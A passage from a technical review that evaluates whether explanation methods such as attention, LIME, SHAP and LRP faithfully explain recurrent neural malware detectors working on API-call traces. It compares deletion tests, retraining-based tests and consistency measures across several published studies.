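$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \bigl(b(r)-p(r)\bigr)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \bigl(b(r)-b(1)\bigr)\,dr}.$$

A value of 0 means the method does no better than chance, while 100% would mean that masking the first few words destroyed all the useful information.

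The networks were bidirectional LSTMs with attention, the same design that Jain and Wallace used when they found low correlations between attention and other measures. The table gives the average RACU, in per cent, over five training runs.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Attention | Gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia (hospital records) | 2,267 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
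| Diabetes (hospital records) | 2,207 | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 181 | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 20 | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 16 | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| bAbI-1 (artificial questions) | 38 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| bAbI-2 | 96 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| bAbI-3 | 308 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

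Attention was best or close to the best on every dataset except SST. This is the most favourable result for raw attention on recurrent networks, and it agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter's finding that an LSTM's attention weights helped a simpler network classify the same texts. In both experiments, attention picked out words that are useful for the task. Neither experiment shows whether a particular network relied on those words for a particular text, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their test evaluates an architecture and not a single trained model.

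The texts in both sets of hospital records are about as long as many API-call traces, but attention scored 66.5% on one set and 7.6% on the other. Neither the length of the texts nor the design of the network predicts that difference. A method's score on a transformer doesn't predict its score on an LSTM either. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored −13.9% with the LSTM and 56.7% with RoBERTa, a transformer.

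Madsen and colleagues describe a remaining fault, class leakage. The attributions explain the correct class, so the pattern of masks can reveal that class. Suppose the explanations lead to the masking of `RegSetValueExW` in malicious traces but not in benign ones. In the next round, a visible `RegSetValueExW` indicates that the trace is benign, and accuracy can rise after masking. Leakage therefore makes a method look less faithful than it is. Masking 10% at a time also leaves some redundant words in place during each round. Masking one word per round would be more exact but would require training a new network for every word.

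The test is practical when the explanations are quick to compute. On one graphics processor, it took 17 minutes for the Diabetes records with attention and 1 hour 46 minutes with integrated gradients. Madsen and colleagues left out SHAP because it was too slow, and they did not test LIME or LRP.

Retraining is unnecessary if the original model can already handle masked inputs. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) trains language models on partly masked texts and adds a statistical check that each masked input still resembles the training data. Developers can then test an explanation on the same model it explains, so the result applies to that model, even for a single text. They must plan the test before training, so the method doesn't work for a detector already in use that was trained without masks. For a new detector, they could mask random calls while training an LSTM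 on traces, but they would have to make sure that it still caught as much malware.

### Tasks with a known answer

Researchers can avoid the problem of altered inputs by designing a task where they know which inputs the network must use. Arras, Osman and colleagues did this with arithmetic. Each position in a sequence held either a distracting number or one of two relevant numbers, with a separate input entry for each kind. The LSTM had to add the two relevant numbers or, in a second task, subtract the later from the earlier.

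Each task used 50 LSTMs with a single memory cell, trained on sequences of 4 to 10 positions. The explanations were tested on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 positions, which the networks solved almost perfectly. A correct explanation gives all the relevance to the two relevant numbers. In the subtraction task, the attribution to the first number should also have a correlation of 1 with that number's value, and the attribution to the second should have a correlation of −1 with its value.

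| Method | Addition: relevance on the right positions | Subtraction: relevance on the right positions | Subtraction: correlation with first and second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, all relevance to the signal | 99.95% | 99.3% | 0.985 and −0.993 |
| LRP, equal shares for gate and signal | 54.1% | 42.3% | 0.077 and −0.289 |
| LRP, shares in proportion to the values | 18.1% | 15.0% | 0.031 and −0.084 |
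| Gradient × input | 99.7% | 98.3% | 0.979 and −0.988 |
| Leave-one-out (input set to zero) | 99.8% | 25.4% | 0.990 and −0.690 |

Leave-one-out worked for addition, but for subtraction it put only a quarter of its relevance on the right positions. Arras and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar inputs, because the LSTM had always received two relevant numbers and became unreliable when one was missing. This is direct evidence that removing a single item can produce a misleading explanation of an LSTM. It also makes leave-one-out a weaker check for traces, where it is convenient to use.

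Arras and colleagues then ran a deletion test on a bidirectional LSTM that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes. They deleted up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences and scaled the results so that random deletion scores 0 and leave-one-out, measured by the change in probability, scores 100. For sentences the network had classified correctly, the LRP rule that gives all relevance to the signal scored 97, gradient × input 66 and squared gradients 35. The three LRP rules that give some relevance to the gate scored between −3 and 15.

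For misclassified sentences, the words that counted most against the correct class were deleted. LRP scored 49 and gradient × input scored 31, so LRP was less good at finding words that pushed the network towards a mistake.

Leave-one-out defines a perfect score in the deletion test, although it failed the earlier subtraction task. The deletion test could not have revealed that failure, because it changes the input in nearly the same way as leave-one-out. This similarity also gives LIME some advantage but helps LRP less, which makes LRP's score of 97 more impressive.

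The near-perfect results on the arithmetic tasks may not hold for large detectors. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that LRP did worse on these tasks when the LSTM had more memory cells, and a malware detector may have hundreds. They suspect that networks with more cells also store the numbers in their gates, which receive no relevance. They left LIME and SHAP out of the comparison because both rely on sampling.

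There are more natural tasks of this kind for language. Poerner and colleagues joined pieces of different documents and checked whether the word rated most relevant to a class came from a piece of that class. They also checked whether the word rated most relevant to a verb's singular or plural form was its subject. A researcher could similarly splice part of a malicious trace into a benign one, but the result would be another trace that no program made.

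Another option is to plant a shortcut in real data. For example, a tester can add a rare, harmless call to every malicious training trace, then check whether the explanations highlight it. Madsen and colleagues consider this the best alternative to their own test. But they note that a network may behave quite differently on inputs without the shortcut, so a method that highlights it may still fail on ordinary inputs.

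### Normalised scores

Even with perfect explanations, two networks can get different deletion scores. Edin and colleagues show this with two simple models that each compute a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Both models return 1.0, and the weights are the correct explanation for each. Comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mostly on one input.

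How a model combines its inputs also changes the limits. The highest comprehensiveness any ranking can reach is 0.60 if the model needs only one input from each of two pairs, and 0.925 if it needs both inputs from each pair. A detector that accepts several calls as interchangeable evidence would therefore tend to get low scores, however good its explanations were.

Edin and colleagues correct for this by searching for the removal orders with the lowest and highest AOPC for each input, then rescaling:

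$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}}-\text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}.$$

For the toy trace, the limits are 0.467 and 0.767. The LIME and SHAP rankings score 1 on normalised comprehensiveness, and the attention display scores 0.11. A random ranking averages 0.59, so normalised scores still need a random baseline.

On short restaurant and shop reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one transformer and around 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first but poor for the second. Normalisation often changed the ranking of the models, but it rarely changed the ranking of explanation methods for the same model. Someone choosing a method for one detector can therefore usually skip normalisation. It matters when developers claim that a new detector is easier to explain than the old one, or want to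 know how close a score is to the best possible.

Trying every order is feasible only for very short inputs, so Edin and colleagues keep a small number of promising orders at each step of the search. With five such orders, a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes on a fast graphics processor. By their formula, a trace of 1,024 calls would need about 5.2 million runs of the detector. On one news dataset, the limits became stable only with 1,000 orders, perhaps because the models responded to combinations of words. Normalisation also doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, since the order with the highest AOPC may be the one whose unfamiliar inputs disrupt the network's predictions fastest.

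### Six methods on four security systems

Warnecke and colleagues compared explanation methods on security data in 2019. They rebuilt four published systems:

- a detector of Android malware from static features, with 129,013 apps
- a detector of malicious PDF files from 135 features, with 10,000 documents
- a detector of Android malware from bytecode, with 2,123 apps
- an LSTM that finds vulnerable C and C++ code, with 39,757 code samples

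The first two are simple feedforward networks and the third is a convolutional network. The LSTM has 300 cells and reads 50 tokens at a time. It reached an accuracy of 90.8% and an F1 score of 0.819.

The six methods were LIME, LEMNA, SHAP, gradients, integrated gradients and LRP. LIME and LEMNA used 500 altered copies of each sample, and LEMNA combined three linear models. SHAP was run with the standard KernelSHAP software. LRP used a stabiliser of 0.001, and integrated gradients used 256 steps for the LSTM and 64 for the other networks. Warnecke and colleagues computed the deletion curves by setting features to zero in the two feedforward networks, replacing bytecode instructions with ones that do nothing, and setting the LSTM's token embeddings to zero.

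They also measured sparsity, because an analyst can check only a few features. They scaled the attributions to between −1 and 1 and plotted the share within a distance $r$ of zero against $r$. The area under that curve is close to 1 if almost all the attributions are near zero. This measures only how concentrated an explanation is, so a method that highlighted just three irrelevant tokens would score very well.

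| Method | Area under deletion curve, LSTM (lower is better) | Same, average of four systems | Sparsity, LSTM (higher is sparser) | Seconds per sample, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.571 | 0.582 | 0.745 | 0.030 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.574 | 0.431 | 0.839 | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.625 | 0.454 | 0.827 | 0.029 |
| LEMNA | 0.764 | 0.702 | 0.416 | 6.1 |
| Gradients | 0.856 | 0.600 | 0.816 | 0.00076 |
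| SHAP | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.813 | 5.0 |

On average over the four systems, LRP was clearly better than LIME, and Warnecke and colleagues recommend LRP and integrated gradients for security in general. But LIME did better than LRP on the LSTM, the only recurrent network in the comparison, where it had the lower area. Using the overall ranking to support LRP for a recurrent malware detector therefore means relying on results from other kinds of network.

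The LSTM result also has weaknesses as a guide to API-call traces. Each code sample had only 50 tokens, so 500 altered copies gave LIME about ten per coefficient, far more than it would have for a long trace. On the bytecode detector, which has much longer inputs, LIME's area was 0.919 and LRP's was 0.504, so input length may matter more than the type of network. LIME also makes its altered copies by setting entries to zero, much as the test does. The comparison has no random ranking, so it is unclear how much of each fall came from the zeros themselves.

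SHAP's poor result on short inputs is harder to explain. One possible cause is the weight KernelSHAP gives to nearly empty copies of a sample, which may be a poor guide to the effect of the first few deletions from the complete sample. Confirming this would require testing other sample sizes and replacements.

One code sample contained a buffer overflow, an error that writes past the end of reserved memory. Integrated gradients highlighted a call that fills a block of memory, while LIME highlighted a later call that copies memory and marked the filling call as evidence against a vulnerability. An analyst would look at a different line depending on which explanation they saw. Warnecke and colleagues also found that the explanations for the LSTM often highlighted semicolons, brackets and equals signs, which suggests that the model had learned peculiarities of its training data.

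The run times for LIME, LEMNA and SHAP exclude the time needed to create and classify the altered copies. LIME is therefore slower than LRP in practice, even though the table gives them almost the same time. Speed also limits which tests are practical. Recursive ROAR needs new explanations for every sample in every round. At the speeds in the table, explaining all 39,757 code samples once would take LRP 19 minutes and SHAP 55 hours.

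LEMNA and SHAP share LIME's difficulty with benign samples. On the static Android features, fewer than 5% of the altered copies changed the verdict for 66.3% of all samples. On the bytecode, this was true of 44.9% of samples. Most of these samples were benign in both cases. SHAP returned only zeros for one benign app.

The problem was much less common with the LSTM, where only 7.1% of samples fell below the 5% mark. But the LSTM detects vulnerable code rather than malware, and a detector of malicious traces could behave more like the Android systems. Its developers can check by counting how many altered copies of their benign traces change the verdict. If almost nothing changes the score, deletion curves for benign traces are also hard to interpret, because every ranking produces a nearly flat curve.

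Warnecke and colleagues did not test attention.

### Program traces and system logs

Studies of program behaviour often check explanations by inspection. *To believe or not to believe* (2019) used 1,249 benign and 1,314 malicious traces of a program opening PDF files. The traces listed the blocks of machine code the program executed. An LSTM predicted each next block, and each prediction became a pixel in an image, white if correct and black if incorrect. A second network classified these images with 100% accuracy. The explanation of one malicious image marked several spots in a long run of wrong predictions. At that point in the trace, the program made the same indirect call several hundred times in a row.

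This finding is useful to an analyst, but it is evidence only that the explanation is plausible. The image classifier may have relied on something else in the same image, which a deletion test could have checked. The explanation also concerned the image classifier, not the LSTM.

Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, used data closer to API-call traces: system logs with 29 types of event. Their LSTM processed ten events at a time and detected anomalies with an F1 score of 94.3%. For one anomalous sequence, gradients and DeepLIFT gave the most relevance to the first event, while LIME and integrated gradients gave the most to a different type of event. A security expert with more than ten years of experience thought the first event should not have been ranked highest.

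The expert's opinion cannot settle which method was faithful, because the network may have used the first event for a bad reason. Ten events have only 1,024 possible subsets, so a complete test could have run the LSTM on every one. The scores would have given exact Shapley values and a deletion curve for every order of removal, although the LSTM might have been unreliable on subsets unlike its training data.

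More recent malware research has moved towards expert labels. *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* (2026) measures how far a transformer's attention overlaps with program behaviours that people had labelled as malicious. It criticises deletion-style scores because they don't compare explanations with an independent answer. If a classifier mistakes a harmless compiler artefact for malware, an explanation that highlights the artefact gets a good deletion score.

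An explanation that exposes a classifier's mistake should pass a test of faithfulness. Overlap with expert labels combines two questions: whether the classifier uses malicious behaviour, and whether the explanation shows what the classifier uses. Low overlap doesn't reveal whether the classifier or the explanation is at fault, and even with high overlap, the explanation could have missed an artefact that contributed to the verdict. Developers who want to answer both questions need a deletion test as well as the labels.

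Other recent studies use explanation methods without comparing them. *Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* (2026) describes a detector that monitors running programs with an LSTM. A case study applies LIME to the hardware trace of one ransomware sample so that an analyst can follow the alarm back to the recorded signals. Qu and colleagues applied simple local models, gradients and attention to classifiers of API-call sequences to find out which parts of a call matter.

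The table lists the scores of the four methods on recurrent networks. A dash means that none of these studies gives a score for that combination.

| Method | Model | Data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | LSTM | Source code | Deletion curve, Warnecke and colleagues | Area 0.571 (lower is better) |
| LIME | Convolutional layers and bidirectional GRU | API-call traces | Example explanations, Maniriho and colleagues | — |
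| SHAP | LSTM | Source code | Deletion curve, Warnecke and colleagues | Area 0.869 |
| SHAP | LSTM or GRU | API-call traces | — | — |
| LIME and SHAP | LSTM or GRU | Tasks with a known answer | — | — |
| LRP | LSTM | Source code | Deletion curve, Warnecke and colleagues | Area 0.625 |
| LRP | LSTM with one memory cell | Subtraction of two numbers | Known answer, Arras and colleagues | 99.3% of relevance on the right positions |
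| LRP | Bidirectional LSTM | Sentences from film reviews | Deletion of up to three words, Arras and colleagues | 97 (random 0, leave-one-out 100) |
| LRP | LSTM or GRU | API-call traces | — | — |
| Attention | Bidirectional LSTM | Eight text datasets | Recursive ROAR, Madsen and colleagues | 7.6% to 77.7% (random 0%) |
| Attention | LSTM | Source code | — | — |
| Attention | LSTM or GRU | API-call traces | — | — |

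## Consistency across runs, retrained models, methods and datasets

A deletion test scores one explanation of one network, but an analyst may get a different explanation of the same alarm by running the method again, retraining the detector or switching to another method. A faithful method should give the same explanation in only some of these cases, although people call all of these differences inconsistency.

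| What changes | What stays the same | When the explanation should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The random numbers the method draws | Trace, network and method | Always |
| The network | Trace and method | If the new network uses the same calls in the same way |
| The method | Trace and network | If both methods measure the same quantity |
| The dataset or the trace | Method | If the network relies on the same calls in both |

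### Measures of agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. The participants typically looked at the top five to ten features of an explanation. Most also cared about the order and signs of those features, but nearly all thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable.

Top-$k$ overlap is the share of calls that two lists of length $k$ have in common. If $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the two lists, then

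$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{k}.$$

Some studies report the Jaccard similarity, $|A_k \cap B_k| / |A_k \cup B_k|$, which is lower than the overlap unless the lists are identical or share no calls. Two lists of ten calls with five in common have an overlap of 0.50 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.33.

Rank correlation compares complete rankings, using either Kendall's $\tau$ or Spearman's coefficient, which correlates the positions. Sign agreement is the share of the $k$ calls that appear in both lists with the same sign, and rank agreement is the share that appear in both at the same position.

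Suppose one explanation lists `RegSetValueExW` (+), `NtDelayExecution` (+) and `NtCreateFile` (+), and another lists `RegSetValueExW` (+), `NtCreateFile` (−) and `LdrLoadDll` (+). The overlap is 2/3, but sign agreement and rank agreement are each 1/3.

Overlap also depends on the length of the trace. Two random lists of ten calls have an average overlap of 0.20 if the trace has 50 calls and 0.01 if it has 1,000. When a trace repeats calls, overlap depends on whether they are matched by position or by type. If two explanations each pick ten of a program's 300 `NtDelayExecution` calls and share none of them, the overlap is 0 by position and 1 by type, so both figures are worth reporting.

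### Repeated runs

Warnecke and colleagues explained the same samples three times with each method and measured the average overlap between the top ten features from each run, or the top 50 for the much longer Android bytecode.

| Method | LSTM, source code | PDF features | Static Android features | Android bytecode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0.480 | 0.040 |
| SHAP | 0.440 | 0.411 | 0.257 | 0.007 |
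| LEMNA | 0.416 | 0.304 | 0.4205 | 0.016 |
| LRP, gradients, integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the LSTM, which read 50 tokens at a time, four or five of LIME's top ten tokens recurred in another run, compared with two expected by chance. On the bytecode, only two of LIME's top 50 instructions recurred. SHAP's lists shared about one instruction in every three comparisons.

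Attributions vary between runs because LIME, KernelSHAP and LEMNA draw new masks each time, which gives each attribution a random error. Suppose two calls have true coefficients of 0.10 and 0.09, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, about 36% of runs rank the two calls in the wrong order. Using four times as many altered copies halves the standard error and reduces this to 24%, and using sixteen times as many reduces it to 8%. In a long trace, many calls have similar attributions near the cutoff for the top ten, so random error can change which ones are included. The bytecode was an extreme case because LIME had far fewer altered copies than there were instructions.

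In experiments on text classifiers, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that attribution rankings could differ considerably between runs even when the mean squared error between the attributions was low. Rankings also became less stable as texts grew longer, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens.

Fixing the random seed raises the overlap between runs to 1.000 because the software draws the same masks every time, but it does not make the estimates more accurate. The analyst cannot tell that another seed would have produced a different list. Reporting how often each call reaches the top ten across 20 runs with different seeds is more informative.

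LRP, gradients and integrated gradients use no random numbers, so their perfect scores follow from their design and are not evidence of faithfulness. A method that always listed the first ten calls of a trace would also score 1.000. On the LSTM, gradients were perfectly stable but did much worse than LIME in the deletion test. A few decisive tokens may have appeared in all of LIME's lists while the less important ones changed, or many tokens may have been interchangeable. Measuring the overlap for the top one, three and ten tokens would help distinguish these two possibilities.

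Instability is therefore a poor reason to reject a method outright. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) excluded LIME and SHAP from its combined explanations because both scored well below DeepLIFT on robustness when explaining the same neural network on tabular data. A similar rule would have excluded the method with the best deletion curve on Warnecke and colleagues' LSTM.

### Retrained and copied models

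Retraining a detector may change which API calls it relies on without changing its classifications. If two calls always occur together in the training data, one network may rely on the first and another on the second. Both networks can then classify every real trace the same way, but a faithful explanation method should still attribute their classifications to different calls.

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) compared pairs of transformers that differed only in the random initial weights of their final layers. The models classified headlines, film reviews and biographies, and the researchers compared them only on texts where both made the same prediction. As a control, they compared a trained model with one whose final layers were untrained, with random weights. The table gives the Jaccard similarity between the two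 models' top 25% of tokens, averaged over 16 combinations of dataset and transformer. Two random selections of 25% of the tokens would score about 0.14.

| Method | Two trained networks | Trained and untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Gradients averaged over noisy copies | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

For SHAP, 0.65 means that nearly 80% of the highlighted tokens were the same. Gradient explanations overlapped slightly more, but they overlapped just as much with those from an untrained network, so the overlap reveals little about what the final layers had learned. Only SHAP explanations differed clearly between trained and untrained networks. The control kept the pretrained part of each transformer intact, which may explain some of the similarity. An LSTM trained from scratch on traces has no pretrained part, so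 its developers could use a network with entirely random weights as the control.

LRP gives the same explanation each time it is run on the same network, but the explanation can change when the network is retrained. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 transformers per task with different seeds and kept those with equivalent accuracy. They correlated each network's LRP explanation with the average explanation from the others. When every sentence contained either "John" or "James", the correlation was almost perfect. When they replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7.

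The result for the second class matters for malware detection because a detector may classify a trace as benign mainly for its lack of suspicious calls. LRP can only assign relevance to calls that are present, so its explanations of benign verdicts may vary more between retrained detectors than its explanations of malware verdicts. Attention weights can also vary between retrained LSTMs, although Wiegreffe and Pinter found that how much they varied depended heavily on the dataset.

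*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) argues that explaining only one model is insufficient if equally good models have different explanations. This is right for a researcher who wants to know which calls characterise a malware family. But an analyst who wants to know why a particular detector raised an alarm needs an explanation of that detector, even if retrained versions of it would have relied on different calls.

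Retraining sometimes changes LIME and SHAP explanations very little. In *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020) explained Android malware classifiers that used 295 static features. They trained random forests with 98 to 101 trees and compared the forests' explanations of each app. The overlap was about 0.85 for LIME and SHAP, and below 0.4 on average for LEMNA. LIME agreed more across these forests than across repeated runs on Warnecke and colleagues' networks. The small number of features probably helped.

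Warnecke and colleagues also tested copies trained on the original networks' predictions. A customer who can only get scores from a remote detector could train such a copy and apply LRP to it. The originals were the two feedforward networks, and the copies had one, two or three layers. LRP's top ten features for a copy and its original overlapped by about 0.7 on static Android features and 0.55 on PDF features. The Android copies agreed more with each other, at about 0.85. A copy may still be better than an unstable sampling method, but three or more of its top ten features may not be in the original's list.

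As the toy classifier showed, LRP can produce different explanations for two networks even when both return identical scores for every trace. LIME and SHAP use only the scores, so their explanations of the two networks would differ only by sampling error.

When the explanation for a trace changes between two versions of a detector, developers can test whether the detector's behavior changed too. They list the top ten calls for each version, delete each list separately from the full trace, and run both versions on both shortened traces. If each version's score falls most when its own top ten calls are deleted, the two versions probably rely on different calls. If deleting either list lowers both scores equally, developers can learn little about the detectors from the difference between the lists.

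Grouping calls may also make explanations more consistent. *More Than Words* (2021) attributed the output of text classifiers to whole sentences instead of tokens, and agreement between differently initialised networks was higher in 8 of 12 cases. Part of the gain may be due to chance, because two random choices of the top sentence in a four-sentence text agree a quarter of the time. Agreement would also need to be corrected for chance if a trace were divided into a few groups of calls that use the same handle.

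### Different methods on the same network

Jain and Wallace judged attention partly by its agreement with other measures of importance. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) tested whether those measures agree with each other. They used the same bidirectional LSTM design as Jain and Wallace and explained 500 texts from each of five datasets. The table gives the average Kendall's $\tau$. The second column shows attention's agreement with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two gradient-based versions of SHAP.

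| Dataset | Attention and the other methods | LIME and integrated gradients | Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.20–0.25 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.11–0.14 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.20–0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| SNLI (same task) | 0.22–0.32 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Quora (are two questions duplicates?) | 0.01–0.10 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

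On film reviews, attention agreed with the other methods clearly less than they agreed with each other, but on SNLI it agreed with them about as well. Agreement among the methods other than attention averaged 0.11 on DistilBERT, a small transformer, and 0.43 on the LSTM.

Neely and colleagues also found that replacing the LSTM's learned attention with uniform weights changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset. This makes attention's low agreement less surprising, since there is little reason for weights that barely affect accuracy to mark the important words.

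Sampling error can't explain all the disagreement between methods. Krishna and colleagues explained an LSTM that sorts news into four topics. They either ran LIME and KernelSHAP until the results settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was still only 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4. Among the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. That score overstates the disagreement, because even a small shift in position counts as disagreement and random rankings would score about 0.02.

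Methods can also disagree on the sign of an attribution. In the system-log example from Bhusal and colleagues, gradients and DeepLIFT ranked the first event highest, but several other methods gave it negative relevance. For one Android app in Fan and colleagues' study, LIME gave the permission to read text messages an attribution of +0.011, while SHAP gave it −0.085. The average overlap across that study's five methods, two of which produce rules, was below 0.3 on every dataset.

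Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they can measure different effects. Suppose a detector starts at 0.10, adds 0.50 if a trace contains call *d*, call *e* or both, and adds 0.20 if it contains call *f*. For a trace with all three, leave-one-out gives *d* and *e* zero and *f* 0.20. SHAP gives *d* and *e* 0.25 each and *f* 0.20. Call *f* therefore ranks first under leave-one-out and last under SHAP, although both calculations are correct.

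Disagreement between two attributions reveals an error when an analyst interprets both as measuring the same thing. If the analyst takes both attributions of the text-message permission as the effect of removing it from that app, at least one has the wrong sign. Running the classifier on the app with the permission removed would show which.

Agreement doesn't prove that methods are right, either. On IMDb, integrated gradients and the version of SHAP built on it had a $\tau$ of 0.94. They share most of their calculation, so they would share most of its faults. Neely and colleagues therefore criticise studies that treat closer agreement with an established method as evidence of faithfulness. Mohankumar and colleagues, for example, reported that their modified LSTM's attention agreed better with integrated gradients.

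*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), the extended version of a 2021 paper, recommends trying several methods and having people check which explanations match their intuition. That check tests plausibility, not faithfulness. The 2021 version recommends using tests designed to measure the quality of explanations, which is better advice for anyone auditing a detector.

Practitioners often have no such test available. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations of a neural network that used seven features. In 86% of responses, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, yet SHAP had the worst average deletion curve in Warnecke and colleagues' comparison.

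### Different datasets and altered inputs

A ranking of methods from one dataset may not hold on another. SHAP came last in Warnecke and colleagues' deletion tests but first in Zafar and colleagues'. Zafar and colleagues had to remove 22% of the tokens in SHAP's order to change a BERT transformer's prediction on film-review sentences, compared with 38% in the order given by integrated gradients and 61% in random order. The two studies also used different models, removal rules and measures, so the data alone may not explain the reversal.

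Trace length is one likely cause of such differences. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) explained classifiers of business event traces. The correlation between a dataset's average trace length and LIME's stability was −0.66 for a feedforward network and −0.16 for XGBoost. LIME's stability also tended to fall as the number of distinct event sequences grew. SHAP ran out of memory in some settings. LRP draws no samples, so a comparison could favour LIME on short traces and LRP on long ones.

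The ranking of explanation methods can also change with the number of classes. Fan and colleagues changed the values of the top features and checked whether the classifier changed its verdict. For detection, with two classes, LIME did best, followed by the rule-based method LORE, and SHAP was near the bottom. For identifying malware families, with 36 to 179 classes, LIME was still first, but SHAP was second and LORE fell to fourth. The ranking can also depend on the measure. Yu (2024) found in *Explainable AI in Android Malware Detection* that LIME had the highest "consistency rate", 69.94%, and SHAP the highest "soundness rate", 97.41%.

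The features in an explanation also change with the dataset. Fan and colleagues counted how often a feature was both among LIME's top five and helped to reverse a detector's classification. The permission to read the phone's state did both for 97% of the malware in a collection from 2014 to 2018, 46% in one from 2011 to 2014 and 32% in one from 2010 to 2016. Each collection had its own classifier, so the differences may accurately reflect what the classifiers had learned. The collections also came from different sources and contained different malware families, so the time period may not be the only cause.

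The sandbox that records the API-call traces is another source of variation. Two sandboxes may log the same action under different names, so two explanations could point to that action but share no call names. Different start-up routines and time limits can also leave different artefacts in the traces for networks to learn. Researchers could isolate these effects by running the same programs in two sandboxes, mapping the calls to a shared vocabulary and training one network on each set of traces.

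Even within one dataset, programs from the same family may have different explanations. Fan and colleagues compared the top five features in LIME's explanations for programs from 36 Android families, and found an average overlap of 0.84 within families and 0.23 between them. For SHAP, the figures were 0.45 and 0.10. LIME's explanations would be easier to summarise by family, but SHAP's aren't necessarily wrong, because the classifier may have recognised members of one family by different features.

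Explanations can also change when the input is altered slightly. In *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026) trained an LSTM and a GRU to sort network traffic into ten classes. Both were about 96% accurate on ordinary traffic. On deliberately altered traffic, accuracy fell to 61% for the LSTM and 51% for the GRU, and the SHAP explanations changed as well. They used the size of that change and the overlap of the top features as warning signs of manipulation, which helped distinguish altered from ordinary traffic but did not separate them perfectly.

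The change in SHAP's explanations is not necessarily a fault, because many of the predictions had changed too. The results also show that two recurrent networks with almost the same accuracy can respond differently to the same alterations, so a faithful method's explanations of them may rightly differ.

A stricter test of stability is to change an input without changing its predicted class. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) found that attributions for film reviews became less stable when the reviews were paraphrased, even when the predicted label stayed the same. The stability score fell by roughly 10% in most comparisons involving the transformers BERT and RoBERTa. An equivalent test for malware would be to run the same program twice in the same sandbox, since the order of calls from different threads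 can vary between runs.

A classifier's score can change substantially even when the label stays the same. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes measures that divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, the network's internal representation or its raw output. For an LSTM, comparing the hidden states would show whether the network had processed two traces differently before giving them the same label.

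## What the explanations show on API-call traces

Researchers have explained several classifiers of recorded program behaviour, but have usually judged the explanations by whether the highlighted calls looked suspicious. A December 2025 study by Qu and colleagues compares ways of encoding API calls and then explains some of the resulting classifiers.

### SHAP and attention on sandbox reports

The team took about 44,000 malware reports from the Avast-CTU collection. The collection contains no benign programs, so they downloaded some, ran each for five minutes in the CAPEv2 sandbox and added 44,067 benign reports. They also recorded extra keyloggers, because the collection had very few. They then trained a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and a Transformer to distinguish benign programs and six types of malware from the first 1,024 API calls. The training samples dated from before May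 2019 and the test samples from later.

Each network had two versions. One took separate numerical codes for call names, text arguments, integers and memory addresses as input, while the other took the report as text, with every word as a token.

| Network | Separate codes: accuracy | Separate codes: F1 | Text: accuracy | Text: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.13% | 99.13% | 94.80% | 89.69% |
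| LSTM | 98.61% | 98.15% | 93.13% | 87.39% |
| Transformer | 97.77% | 96.96% | 92.46% | 85.76% |

Without the extra keyloggers, the text versions had similar accuracy but an F1 of only about 76%. This F1 gives every type equal weight, and the text-based CNN recognised almost no keyloggers.

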